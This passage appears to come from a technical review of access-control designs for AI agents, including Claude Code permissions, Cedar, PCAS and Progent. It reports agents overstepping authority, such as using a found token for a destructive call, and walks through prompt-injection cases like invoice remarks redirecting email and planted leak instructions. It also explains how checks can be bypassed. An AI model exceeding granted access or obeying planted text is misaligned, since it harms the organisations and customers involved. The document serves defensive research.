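| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | The requests reached the service, which refused them in three runs |

OpenCode accounted for all five runs with blocked requests and six of the seven in the last row. The difference between three runs and two is too small to mean anything, and each situation had only 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had required in advance for a verdict. In the package test, which had no gate, one agent added the package with the neutral file, and none did with the rules file or with no file.

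The gate's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Dhuri knew which requests to forbid and listed them beforehand. The result doesn't show how well the gate handles dangers that an operator fails to anticipate.

Only the destructive-route test gave a sign that the text helped. Without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs, and with the neutral file it did so in four of five. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not received for the task. With that file, no found token reached the service, though in one run OpenCode tried to use one and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the situation closely resembles PocketOS, and the result suggests that such an instruction is worth writing. The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. The better reason not to treat a text file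 as a control is that nothing outside the model enforces it.

### Approval fatigue

Ask rules and Manual mode depend on a person reading the prompt. People who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the figure most often cited for this problem. Anthropic doesn't state how many prompts or users it counted, or over what period. In August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%.

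A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of 100 prompts were harmless, an attentive user would approve those 97, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it measured whether people noticed a real problem. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a change to its product. Even so, the drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue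 and is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

The change made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Its classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The classifier runs after the permission rules, so deny rules still apply. Auto mode also sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

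As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. An instruction planted in an invoice therefore can't reach the classifier directly. In effect, the classifier derives the task scope from the user's messages, separately for each tool call. On 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority, an early version let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

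Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice works best if they see few other prompts.

### Default deny and sandboxing

Deny rules don't depend on a person staying alert, but whoever writes them has to anticipate everything they should block. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 public denylists for coding agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted this weakness for any policy made up of prohibitions, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule for shell commands is not a security boundary. The weakness is less serious when a rule blocks a whole business tool, such as the one that changes bank details, provided no other tool can make the same change.

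A sounder arrangement is to refuse actions by default. The operator can choose dontAsk mode and write narrow allow rules for the few actions the job needs. This suits routine jobs like the invoice task better than open-ended programming, where nobody can list the necessary actions in advance.

The sandbox adds a limit that does not depend on recognising a command. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses a shell command and any program it starts can reach. This restriction holds even if an injected instruction has misled the model. Claude Code adds its file and domain rules to the sandbox's configuration, so an operator only has to write them once. By default, sandboxed commands also run without most permission prompts.

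The sandbox does not cover MCP tools, so it would not restrict the finance agent's email tool. If the agent sent email from the shell instead, the sandbox could limit it to the company's mail server but could not restrict who received the email. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. For PocketOS, a sandbox that let the agent read only the files for the staging job might have kept it from finding the token. Blocking network access would have helped only if the job did not need to contact Railway.

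OpenAI's Codex also combines approval prompts with a sandbox, and Dhuri used a single option to switch off both. Like Claude Code, it has a mode that reviews actions automatically (Auto-review) and one that gives the agent full access (Full Access). Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injections in July 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access and 5.83% in Auto-review, so automatic review evidently helped. With three Claude models in Claude Code, 0.09% succeeded in bypassPermissions mode and none in auto mode. Most of the gap between the products therefore seems to come from the models, and the test provides little evidence about which permission system is better. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

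## Cedar: policies that permit and forbid

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A Cedar policy can limit an agent's access to invoice 1042 and end that access at 17:00. Claude Code's rules can block a whole finance tool, but an allow rule in its settings can't set either of these limits. An operator can apply Cedar to an agent's tool calls without changing the agent.

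### How Cedar reaches a decision

Every Cedar request has four parts. The principal is the person or program making the request, the action is the requested operation, and the resource is the target of that operation. The context holds other facts, such as the time or the arguments of a tool call.

A Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid` and specifies which principals, actions and resources it covers. For the rule to apply, any `when` condition must be true and any `unless` condition must be false. Cedar allows a request if and only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AUTOCEDAR*).

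Let P₁ to Pₘ be the sets of requests that the permits match, and F₁ to Fₙ the sets that the forbids match. Then

allowed = (P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ) − (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ)

Moving a rule to the top of the file changes nothing, because a union is the same in any order. Adding a permit can't cancel a forbid, because Cedar combines all the permits before subtracting the forbids. If there are no permits, nothing is allowed, so the default is deny.

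### The invoice task in Cedar

Three rules cover the invoice task. The names of the types and actions are invented, and the times are in UTC.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"finance",
  action == Action::"readInvoice",
  resource == Invoice::"1042"
) when {
  context.now >= datetime("2026-10-07T16:30:00Z") &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-10-07T17:00:00Z")
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"finance",
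  action == Action::"emailTotal",
  resource == Invoice::"1042"
) when {
  context.recipient == resource.customer.emailOnFile &&
  context.now >= datetime("2026-10-07T16:30:00Z") &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-10-07T17:00:00Z")
};

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"changeBankDetails",
  resource
);
```

The second rule requires the recipient in the model's tool call to match the address in the company's customer record. A remark in the invoice can change the recipient but not the address on record.

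Suppose the agent makes three requests at 16:40, and a colleague then adds `permit (principal, action, resource);`, which matches everything.

| Request | Rule that matches | Result | Result after the colleague's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1042 | the first permit | allow | allow |
| Read invoice 1043 | none | refuse | allow |
| Change the customer's bank details | the forbid | refuse | refuse |

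The careless permit opens invoice 1043, which was out of reach only because nobody had permitted it. The bank details stay closed.

The role ceiling R needs some care in Cedar. If an operator writes the department's role as another permit, Cedar adds it to the task's permissions, and the agent can read every invoice again. To make R a limit, the operator has to write it as a prohibition with an exception:

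```
forbid (principal == Agent::"finance", action, resource)
unless {
  action in [Action::"readInvoice", Action::"emailTotal",
             Action::"changeBankDetails"]
};
```

This removes everything outside R and leaves (R ∩ T) − D, as in the formula for A(t). As with the ABAC rules, a busy department would have the rules refer to a task record instead of naming invoice 1042.

### Where the check happens

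AWS sells a service for running agents called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its policy feature, which uses Cedar, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The check takes place at a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools:

1. The model outputs a tool call, and the agent's program sends it to the gateway.
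2. The gateway evaluates the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments against the Cedar rules.
3. If the rules allow the call, the gateway passes it to the tool. Otherwise the tool never receives it.

AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that attaching a policy engine with no rules blocks every tool. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always refuse. For trials, AWS notes, a LOG_ONLY mode records the engine's decisions without enforcing them. The engine blocks nothing in this mode until the operator switches it to ENFORCE.

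In AgentCore the resource is the gateway, so a condition has to check the invoice number as an argument. The current time is available as `context.system.now`. The address on file is harder to check, because AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* mentions two sources for conditions, the tool's parameters and the caller's OAuth token, and a customer's email address is unlikely to be in the token. The operator could write the address into the rule for each job, but a simpler solution is an email tool that accepts only an invoice number and looks up the address itself, so the model doesn't have to supply it.

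A Cedar rule can give the wrong result if the model supplies the values it checks. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the model's tool call. Another rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but that date also comes from the tool call. If a customer persuades the agent that an old order is recent, the refund will go through unless the refund tool checks the date against the real order. Analyzing the policy's text wouldn't find this problem, because the policy is logically sound.

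The gateway can only check calls that pass through it. The agent at PocketOS called its cloud provider directly with a token from a file, so a gateway enforcing a Cedar policy would never have received the request.

### Roles and tool permissions at Redpanda

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, uses Cedar in its Agentic Data Plane, a platform for running agents and connecting them to tools. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the platform turns each role assignment into permits, which Cedar evaluates with the other rules. A forbid therefore overrides whatever a role grants, including roles assigned later.

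A new agent on the platform can list the tools on every connected server but can't call any of them. Redpanda also supplies a set of prohibitions called the agent capability ceiling, which customers can't edit. It stops agents from creating credentials, changing API keys or lifting a kill switch, even if an administrator has written a permit for one of these actions.

For the invoice task, an operator could permit the invoice and email tools by name and forbid the tool that changes bank details. Redpanda's documented conditions can test tags, ownership and the caller's network address, but not a tool's arguments or the time. Limiting the agent to invoice 1042 until 17:00 would therefore again require a purpose-built tool.

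The prohibition also needs different wording here, because when an agent acts for a user, the platform authorises its requests as that user. This stops the colleague from marketing from getting an invoice through the finance agent, since the agent can't call a tool that the colleague may not call. But a rule that begins `forbid (principal is Agent, …)` won't match when a clerk uses the agent, because the principal is then the clerk. The operator should forbid every principal from using the tool that changes bank details, and let staff make those changes in the finance system itself.

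A prohibition that nothing overrides can also lock out the person who wrote it. Redpanda gives the example of a rule that forbids all actions from outside two ranges of network addresses. An administrator connecting from any other address can't edit or delete that rule until they reconnect from a permitted range. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same property to shut off every tool in an emergency with a single `forbid` that has no conditions.

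Redpanda's documentation warns that a saved policy change takes a while to reach the enforcement points, so a new prohibition doesn't take effect immediately. It also warns that if a forbid policy fails with an error during evaluation, the platform refuses the request, which is safer than allowing it but can block far more than the policy's author intended.

### Starting from deny or from allow

Cedar denies requests by default, but one line can reverse that. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) does this in a set of rules for agents that work with medical records. The base file has a rule called default_allow, which permits every action, and the other files forbid particular ones.

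This policy set therefore runs the risk Saltzer and Schroeder described, that a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed because it doesn't soon bring a complaint, as a forgotten permission does. The clinical rules show two less obvious ways a prohibition can go missing.

New tools are one problem with default_allow. The rule that requires a clinician's confirmation before a write lists four tools by name. If the hospital adds a fifth, which records allergies, the rule doesn't cover it, so default_allow lets the agent write without asking. Under default deny, the agent couldn't use the new tool until somebody wrote a permit for it, and that person would at least have to think about confirmation.

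Missing data can also keep a forbid rule from applying. Several rules depend on a component that tracks the session, for example to detect when an agent opens a second patient's record. The rule against this applies only if the session data is present and shows a mismatch. If the component isn't running, the condition is false, so the forbid doesn't match and the agent can read the second record. Mondl and colleagues say that their system blocks actions when the policy engine fails, but in this case the engine is working normally. Their confirmation rule avoids the problem because it forbids a write unless the session data shows a confirmation, so it blocks every write when that data is missing.

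Redpanda's platform also treats permits and forbids differently, evidently for the same reason. A rule can cover a group of actions, such as "get", and the group grows whenever a new type of resource supports it. A permit that uses a group must name one type of resource, or the platform refuses to save it. A forbid doesn't have to, because blocking too much is safer than allowing too much.

The clinical policy could keep all its forbids and replace default_allow with a permit for each known tool. This would take a few lines, and a new tool would be denied until someone wrote a permit for it. Allowing by default is still tempting when an organisation already has a working agent and a document full of prohibitions.

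### Policies written by language models

Most organisations write their rules in prose, and someone has to translate them into Cedar. Language models can do much of this work, but a policy that Cedar accepts may still allow the wrong things.

Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. A model might give each user a role and permit anyone whose role is "band member". This policy is valid Cedar, but it lets the members of every band on the site download the album.

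AgentCore can translate ordinary English into Cedar and then check the result. It first confirms that the policy refers to tools and arguments that exist. It then looks for logical faults, such as a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. AWS's tools can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, an author adds a condition to an `unless` clause. The exception then covers fewer orders, so the permit covers more, although the edit seems to make the policy stricter. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have refused. None of these checks would catch the band-member mistake, because they look for general signs of error or compare the policy with an earlier version.

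AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, checks the policy against a statement of what the author wants. A person or a model first approves that statement in small pieces, each tied to a sentence of the requirements. From these pieces the system calculates floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are limits it must stay within. For the invoice task, the floor and the ceiling would both contain only the two permitted calls. A model then writes the policy, and a solver compares it with the floors and ceilings over every possible request. If the policy fails, the model gets an explanation of whether the policy allows too much or too little, with an example if possible, and tries again.

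| Measure | Model on its own | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is valid Cedar | 155 of 221 at the first attempt, 199 within three | 221 of 221 |
| Policy allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 132 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Policy decides a sample request correctly | 109 of 316 | 268 of 316 |

The comparison in the validity row is unfair. AutoCedar started with a finished schema (the list of types and actions that a policy may use) and a finished target, and it had up to 20 attempts, while GPT-5.5 on its own had to write the schema too. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced no valid policies without help. The other two rows use GPT-6-Luna on both sides, and they are a better measure of whether the policies match what was intended. The 316 requests came from requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. On the health records, the unaided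 model wrote such broad actions and generic resources that its policies decided only 51 of 208 requests correctly.

AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 reference cases, and all 197 policies satisfied their own floors and ceilings. Nineteen still differed from the reference because those bounds were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied, so the solver certified a policy that granted too much access. The requirements were also easier than most, because a model had written them from structured specifications and left little implicit. Models also acted as the reviewers. A finance manager who knows what "the address on file" means might catch more errors, or might approve a long list of small items without reading them properly, as people do with permission prompts.

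For their clinical rules, Mondl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the policy, Cedar's own tools to check it for errors and contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether it matched the source document. That document was a synthetic policy of 88 rules from an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, who had enforced 23 of them by hand. To test the new rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of agents that handle medical records, and counted the runs in which the rules blocked at least one call.

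Across three versions of the agent's tools, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs (98%) that tried to write to a record on ordinary tasks, and all 99 such runs on tasks designed to provoke violations. Mondl and colleagues present these rates as evidence of broad coverage, but the rules hardly distinguished between ordinary and hostile runs, and nobody independently judged whether each blocked call should have been blocked.

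The replay explains part of this. The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation. A live agent could respond to the refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recording can't do. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the policy would work tolerably in a hospital or make the agent useless. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off rules that interfere too often.

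The pipeline also derived less from prose than the test results suggest. Of the 29 prohibitions that blocked something, 14 came from the earlier study's program code, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar for a fairer comparison.

### Duties and waivers

Organisations also have rules about what somebody must do. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) object that Cedar covers only permission and prohibition. Their system, AgenticRei, adds obligations (duties that follow from a permitted action) and dispensations (which release an agent from a duty). It also lets one rule take priority over another.

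Their fullest example is a payments agent that may not make high-value payments without approval from the treasury. A large enough payment then creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, but a waiver removes that duty if the other party is legally exempt.

Cedar can handle the treasury approval with a policy that forbids high-value payments *unless* the request carries an approval that the system has verified as coming from the treasury. Joshi and colleagues say that engines like Cedar cannot express a similar override for exporting regulated data, but that claim is too strong. Cedar does lack a way for a second authority to add an exception without editing the original prohibition. This may be a real inconvenience for a company with many overlapping rule-makers, but it is an advantage for the forbidden set D, because nobody can override the ban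 on changing bank details by writing a rule with higher priority.

The objection is stronger on duties. Cedar can only allow or deny an action, so it can't allow one and also require a report afterwards. XACML decisions can carry obligations, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, but the standard doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. AgenticRei does track this. It records each duty with a deadline, adds a description of the duty to the tool's result for the agent to read, and alerts someone if the deadline passes.

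As Joshi and colleagues say, this is tracking rather than enforcement. The agent may ignore the reminder, just as it may ignore a line in CLAUDE.md. An operator could get much the same result from Cedar and a separate program that watches the log of permitted payments and opens a reporting task for each large one. The waiver would be a condition in that program to skip the task for exempt customers.

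An operator can also turn some duties into conditions, for example by permitting an agent to install software only after it has notified the security chief. Standard Cedar considers only the current request, but AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a separate AWS language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and also allows rules that refer to earlier events in a session. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS chose not to extend Cedar because policy sets that use such rules lose Cedar's formal analysis. A report due 15 days after a large payment can't be a condition of that payment, but standard Cedar could forbid further large payments while the company's records show a report overdue.

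Joshi and colleagues' prototype returns decisions in under 10 milliseconds, with simulated credential checks. They demonstrate it with worked examples but report no trial with a working agent, so there is no evidence yet that agents fulfil more of their duties under it.

Duties also conflict with narrow, short-lived access, which their examples don't address. Suppose the finance agent has to record in the ledger by the end of the day that it emailed the total for invoice 1042, but its task scope doesn't include the ledger and its access ends at 17:00. The operator would have to widen the scope and extend the access for one bookkeeping entry. It would be safer for the gateway or the finance system to make the entry as soon as the email goes out, without involving the model.

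## PCAS: forbidding an action because of what came before it

Two permissions that are harmless separately can together allow a leak. Suppose the finance agent answers customers' billing questions. It is allowed to read the private notes that staff keep on each customer, and to send email outside the company. The agent could then read a private note and email the contents to a stranger, and both calls would be permitted.

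A rule that checks one call at a time will usually miss this. When the email call arrives, the enforcement point receives the recipient and the text, but not the fact that the text summarises a note from an earlier call. A Cedar rule could test a flag that another component sets once the agent has opened a private note. With only one flag per session, though, the rule would block every later outside email in that session, and the flag wouldn't carry over to a second agent that receives a summary of the note from the first.

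The risk is greater when a stranger can also put text in front of the model. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites Bhattarai and Vu, who use the term "Lethal Trifecta" for untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. An operator can rule out some combinations before a task starts by not granting both permissions, but the invoice task needs all three.

### A record of what each action depends on

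Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, describe a system that keeps the missing history. They first called it PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems) and have since renamed it FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and tool results, and stores for each event who produced it and which earlier events it depended on. The invoice task produces a short chain:

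1. The clerk's request arrives.
2. The model calls the tool that reads invoice 1042. This call depends on the request.
3. The tool returns the invoice. This result depends on the call.
4. The model calls the email tool. This call depends on everything above, because all of it was in the model's context.

PCAS links each model output to the whole input rather than identifying which sentence in the context led to it. "Depends on" therefore means only that one event could have influenced another. This cautious choice leads PCAS to refuse some innocent actions.

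PCAS enforces its rules by wrapping the functions that common agent frameworks use to run tools, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. It also wraps two Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code might contact a server. When the agent proposes an action, PCAS holds it until the component that decides whether to allow it has received all the events leading up to the action. If PCAS refuses the action, it sends the model an explanation, and the model can try something else.

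### Two lines of Datalog

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. This rule uses invented names, but it follows what Palumbo and colleagues call their toxic-flow policy:

```
Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), DependsOn(a, x), Untrusted(x),
           DependsOn(a, y), Private(y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". The rule denies action a if a is an email to an outside address and depends on some event x that contains untrusted content and some event y that contains private data. A single event can be both x and y.

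Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so `DependsOn` can trace an event to its direct predecessors, their predecessors, and so on through a chain of any length. If one agent reads a private note and summarizes it, and the summary passes through two other agents, an email based on that summary still depends on the note. As in Cedar, PCAS permits an action only if some rule allows it and none denies it.

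This rule also blocks the invoice task. Invoice 1042 has a private total and a remarks field that an outsider can write in. Once the agent has read the invoice, any email to an outside address, including the one the clerk asked for, meets all the rule's conditions.

### Checking an action against the user's request

Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more precise policy, which they call a provenance policy, based on where each value in a tool call came from. It has three main checks.

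When the agent tries to send something out and its context contains untrusted content, the destination check requires every destination to appear in the user's request, in a record the operator maintains, or in another trusted source. An attacker can't bypass the check by adding a second recipient, and a blank destination also leads to a refusal.

For the effect check, the operator sorts consequential tools into classes by what they do, such as deleting, cancelling or changing credentials. PCAS blocks a call unless the user asked for that class of effect in the original request. The check ignores everything the agent read later, so text in an invoice can't authorize the call.

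The target check concerns which item the action affects, because a user who asks the agent to delete one file hasn't agreed to the deletion of others. The target must come from the user or the operator's records. If the user described it indirectly, as in "delete the largest file", PCAS finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. Checking only the latest listing would let the agent delete that file, list the files again and delete the new largest one. PCAS therefore refuses the call if any listing in the agent's context identifies a different file as the largest.

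Suppose the operator classifies the email tool as "send a message", and the clerk asks the agent to email the total of invoice 1042 to the customer's address on file. The invoice includes a remark that a copy should also go to another address.

| Check | Email to the address on file | Email to the address in the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clerk ask for a message? | yes | yes |
| Where did the address come from? | the company's customer record | only the invoice text |
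| Result | allow | refuse |

The agent has read the same untrusted invoice in both cases, so the toxic-flow rule would refuse both emails.

The provenance policy still has gaps. The published destination rule accepts any known destination, so the email would pass if the remark gave another customer's address. To prevent this, an operator would have to limit the rule to the customer on the invoice. The target check also exempts reading, so it doesn't stop the agent from opening invoice 1043 and sending its total to the customer of invoice 1042.

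A history rule could prevent that second leak by blocking any email that depends on an invoice belonging to someone other than the recipient. But if the agent had properly handled invoice 1043 earlier in the same session, the rule would also block its later email about invoice 1042. To avoid this, the operator would need to start each job in a fresh session.

### Security and completed work

In a small first test, an assistant using GPT-4.1-mini read a file with a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". Its prompt forbade such leaks, but without PCAS it sent the plans in all five trials. With the toxic-flow policy, it tried six times to send them, and PCAS blocked every attempt. The assistant also completed its legitimate task every time, but that task was to email a colleague inside the organisation, so the test doesn't show how the policy affects tasks where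 the proper recipient is outside. Mean runtime rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

Results on AgentDojo give a better idea of that drawback. Palumbo and colleagues ran its 97 user tasks and 949 attacked cases five times with GPT-4o. They compared their provenance policy with two alternatives. One is a tool filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request. The other, from an earlier system by Costa and colleagues called FIDES, refuses consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the context and bars confidential data from destinations without clearance. All the figures below come from runs with an extra defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

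| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| With the tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| With the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.2 s |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.7 s |

The attack column excludes cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though PCAS blocked every call the attacker wanted. With AgentDojo's scoring, the attack success rate is also below 1% for both PCAS policies.

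The provenance policy stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it. The much simpler tool filter stopped most of the attacks and reduced task completion by 10 points. The better choice depends on how much damage a successful attack could do. For an agent that can move money, an attack success rate of 3.1% is far too high. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models resist planted instructions better, so the security gain would probably be smaller today.

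The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. Palumbo and colleagues ran its policy inside their own system, without the part of FIDES that hides some tool results from the model. Hiding those results should keep more untrusted text out of the context and so avoid some of the refusals.

Agents often failed to recover from a refusal. Of the 485 runs without an attack under the provenance policy, 151 included at least one refusal, and the agent completed the user's task in only 36 of those 151.

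The results are better where agents tend to break ordinary business rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. They used all 50 of its airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with four trials per task for each model. Every agent had the company's policy in its prompt, and in half the trials PCAS also enforced a Datalog version of it.

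| Tasks | Completed with the prompt only | Completed with PCAS as well |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The gain came from tasks in which PCAS blocked something. On those airline tasks, completion rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while on the rest it stayed at 84.8%. A refusal can evidently help an agent when it explains a mistake, such as adding baggage that the customer didn't ask for. Gemini was an exception, and its completion rate fell slightly in both airline and retail. An earlier version of the paper reported a rise from 48% to 93%, which *Before the Tool Call* repeats, but the newer figures are the ones to use because they cover the full set of airline and retail tasks.

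Enforcement added less than 7% to the mean runtime on τ²-Bench and less than 4% to the cost of model calls. The check took a median of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. Most of the delay in the other tests seems to come from agents retrying after a refusal.

PCAS can also block an action until an earlier step has happened. In a drug-safety system with five GPT-4.1 agents, each new session needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and they answered every question correctly in both cases. The refusal message included an instruction to keep calling the registration tool until the agent got approval, so the test shows that PCAS can enforce an order of steps, but not that anyone exercised judgement over the approvals.

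### What the guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues prove that an action that violates the policy can't execute, as long as PCAS monitors every relevant action and has the correct facts about each one. Either condition can fail in practice. Zhou and Zhang identify the same conditions and group PCAS with other systems that check execution history.

PCAS doesn't check every action. Code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses its wrapped tool functions and web libraries, and the model's final answer to the user isn't a tool call. In AgentDojo, the only attacks that still took effect with the repeated request had the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its reply.

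If a tool starts several tasks at once, PCAS may decide whether to allow an email before it has recorded that another task read a private note. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, another system that rejects prohibited combinations of actions, and note that its guarantee depends on the system considering requests one at a time.

The labels can also be wrong. A person or program has to mark the invoice as private and its remarks as untrusted, and the effect check has to interpret the user's words. In another deployment, Palumbo and colleagues had a language model check whether a reply to a manager revealed why an employee was unavailable. If the model misses a cleverly worded reference to a doctor's appointment, the Datalog rule will work as written but let the reply through, because it relies on a false fact. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns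 probabilities to such facts and carries them through the Datalog rules. That would make the uncertainty visible, but an operator would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Even with perfect records and labels, PCAS enforces only the rules that somebody wrote into its policy. Both τ²-Bench companies require agents to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policies omit this rule. Airline agents broke it in 34.5% of their tool-calling turns without PCAS enforcement and 34.0% with it. The airline's Datalog policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. A customer's agreement to change one booking could therefore count as confirmation for cancelling another.

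### Writing and maintaining the rules

The airline and retail policies each have several dozen rules. For the earlier version of their experiments, Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rules with help from Claude Code and reviewed them by hand. An ordinary operator would need someone who understands the business rules to keep working with someone who can read Datalog. For each new tool, they must decide whether it can send data out, which field holds the destination and what kind of effect it has. If they forget to give a tool an effect class, the effect check never applies to it. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so to end the finance agent's access at 17:00, they must supply timestamps and write the comparison themselves.

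Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline policy. They revised each translation until it agreed with a judge model on a set of recorded decisions, then tested it on three other tasks. Two of the five translations did as well as the handwritten policy, completing all 15 trials. The worst completed 10. Its rules blocked legitimate cancellations because they required a covered reason from every customer, although the airline's policy required one only for cancellations under travel insurance.

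The recorded decisions hadn't exposed this error. They included three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all of them violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts on all three. An operator who tests a prohibition should therefore include actions that the rule must allow.

Some legitimate tasks will still need a combination that the policy forbids. One solution is to require an approval that the agent can't produce itself. In one of the deployments, an agent may share details of an unreleased product with a client only if the event record shows a vice-president's approval in the chain of events leading to that reply. This suits rare requests, but staff who had to approve 200 invoices a day would soon develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code users.

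For routine work, it is better to keep the private data away from the model. An email tool that looks up the customer's address from the invoice number could also fetch the total. The agent would then never read the invoice, so its call would depend only on the clerk's request, and even the two-line toxic-flow rule would allow it.

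## Progent and MetaPermit: checking each tool call against the task

Cedar and PCAS enforce rules written before the agent received its task. Progent, Conseca and MetaPermit use a language model to interpret the user's request, and ordinary code then allows or blocks each tool call based on that interpretation. The operator doesn't have to write rules for every job, but if the model misinterprets the task, the agent gets the wrong permissions.

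### A task as a set of permissions

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, define task-based access control formally, building on the model that Thomas and Sandhu proposed in 1997. For a task t, tools(t) is the set of tools or resources that the task needs, and ops(t, s) is the set of operations that it needs on tool s, such as reading or writing. The permissions for the task are

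Π(t) = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t) and x ∈ ops(t, s)}

The agent receives these permissions when the task starts and loses them when it ends.

The invoice task requires reading from the invoice system and sending through the email system, so Π(t) = {(invoice system, read), (email, send)}. This excludes bank details, but it lets the agent read invoice 1043 and email anyone. An operator could limit reading to invoice 1042 by listing it as a separate resource. The email recipient is harder to limit because it is a value inside the call, which Π(t) can't specify. Π(t) doesn't include the deadline either, so an agent still working at 17:05 can send email because the task hasn't ended.

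The system also needs a source for tools(t) and ops(t, s). Fleming and colleagues explain that a service traditionally looks the task up in a table of known tasks. But an agent that plans its own work will soon produce a task that isn't in the table, so they have a model write Π(t) on the spot.

### Rules over arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the missing values into the rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a range or a text pattern. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, it tells the agent why it blocked a call so the agent can try something else.

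A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything. For the invoice task it might write these rules (the tool names are invented):

```
allow read_invoice        when { id == 1042 }
allow get_customer_email  when { invoice == 1042 }
```

There is no rule for sending email yet, because the model doesn't know the address. Progent can change the policy as the agent works:

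1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the result might require a change. It sees the user's request and the call, but not the result.
2. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver compares the new policy with the old one.

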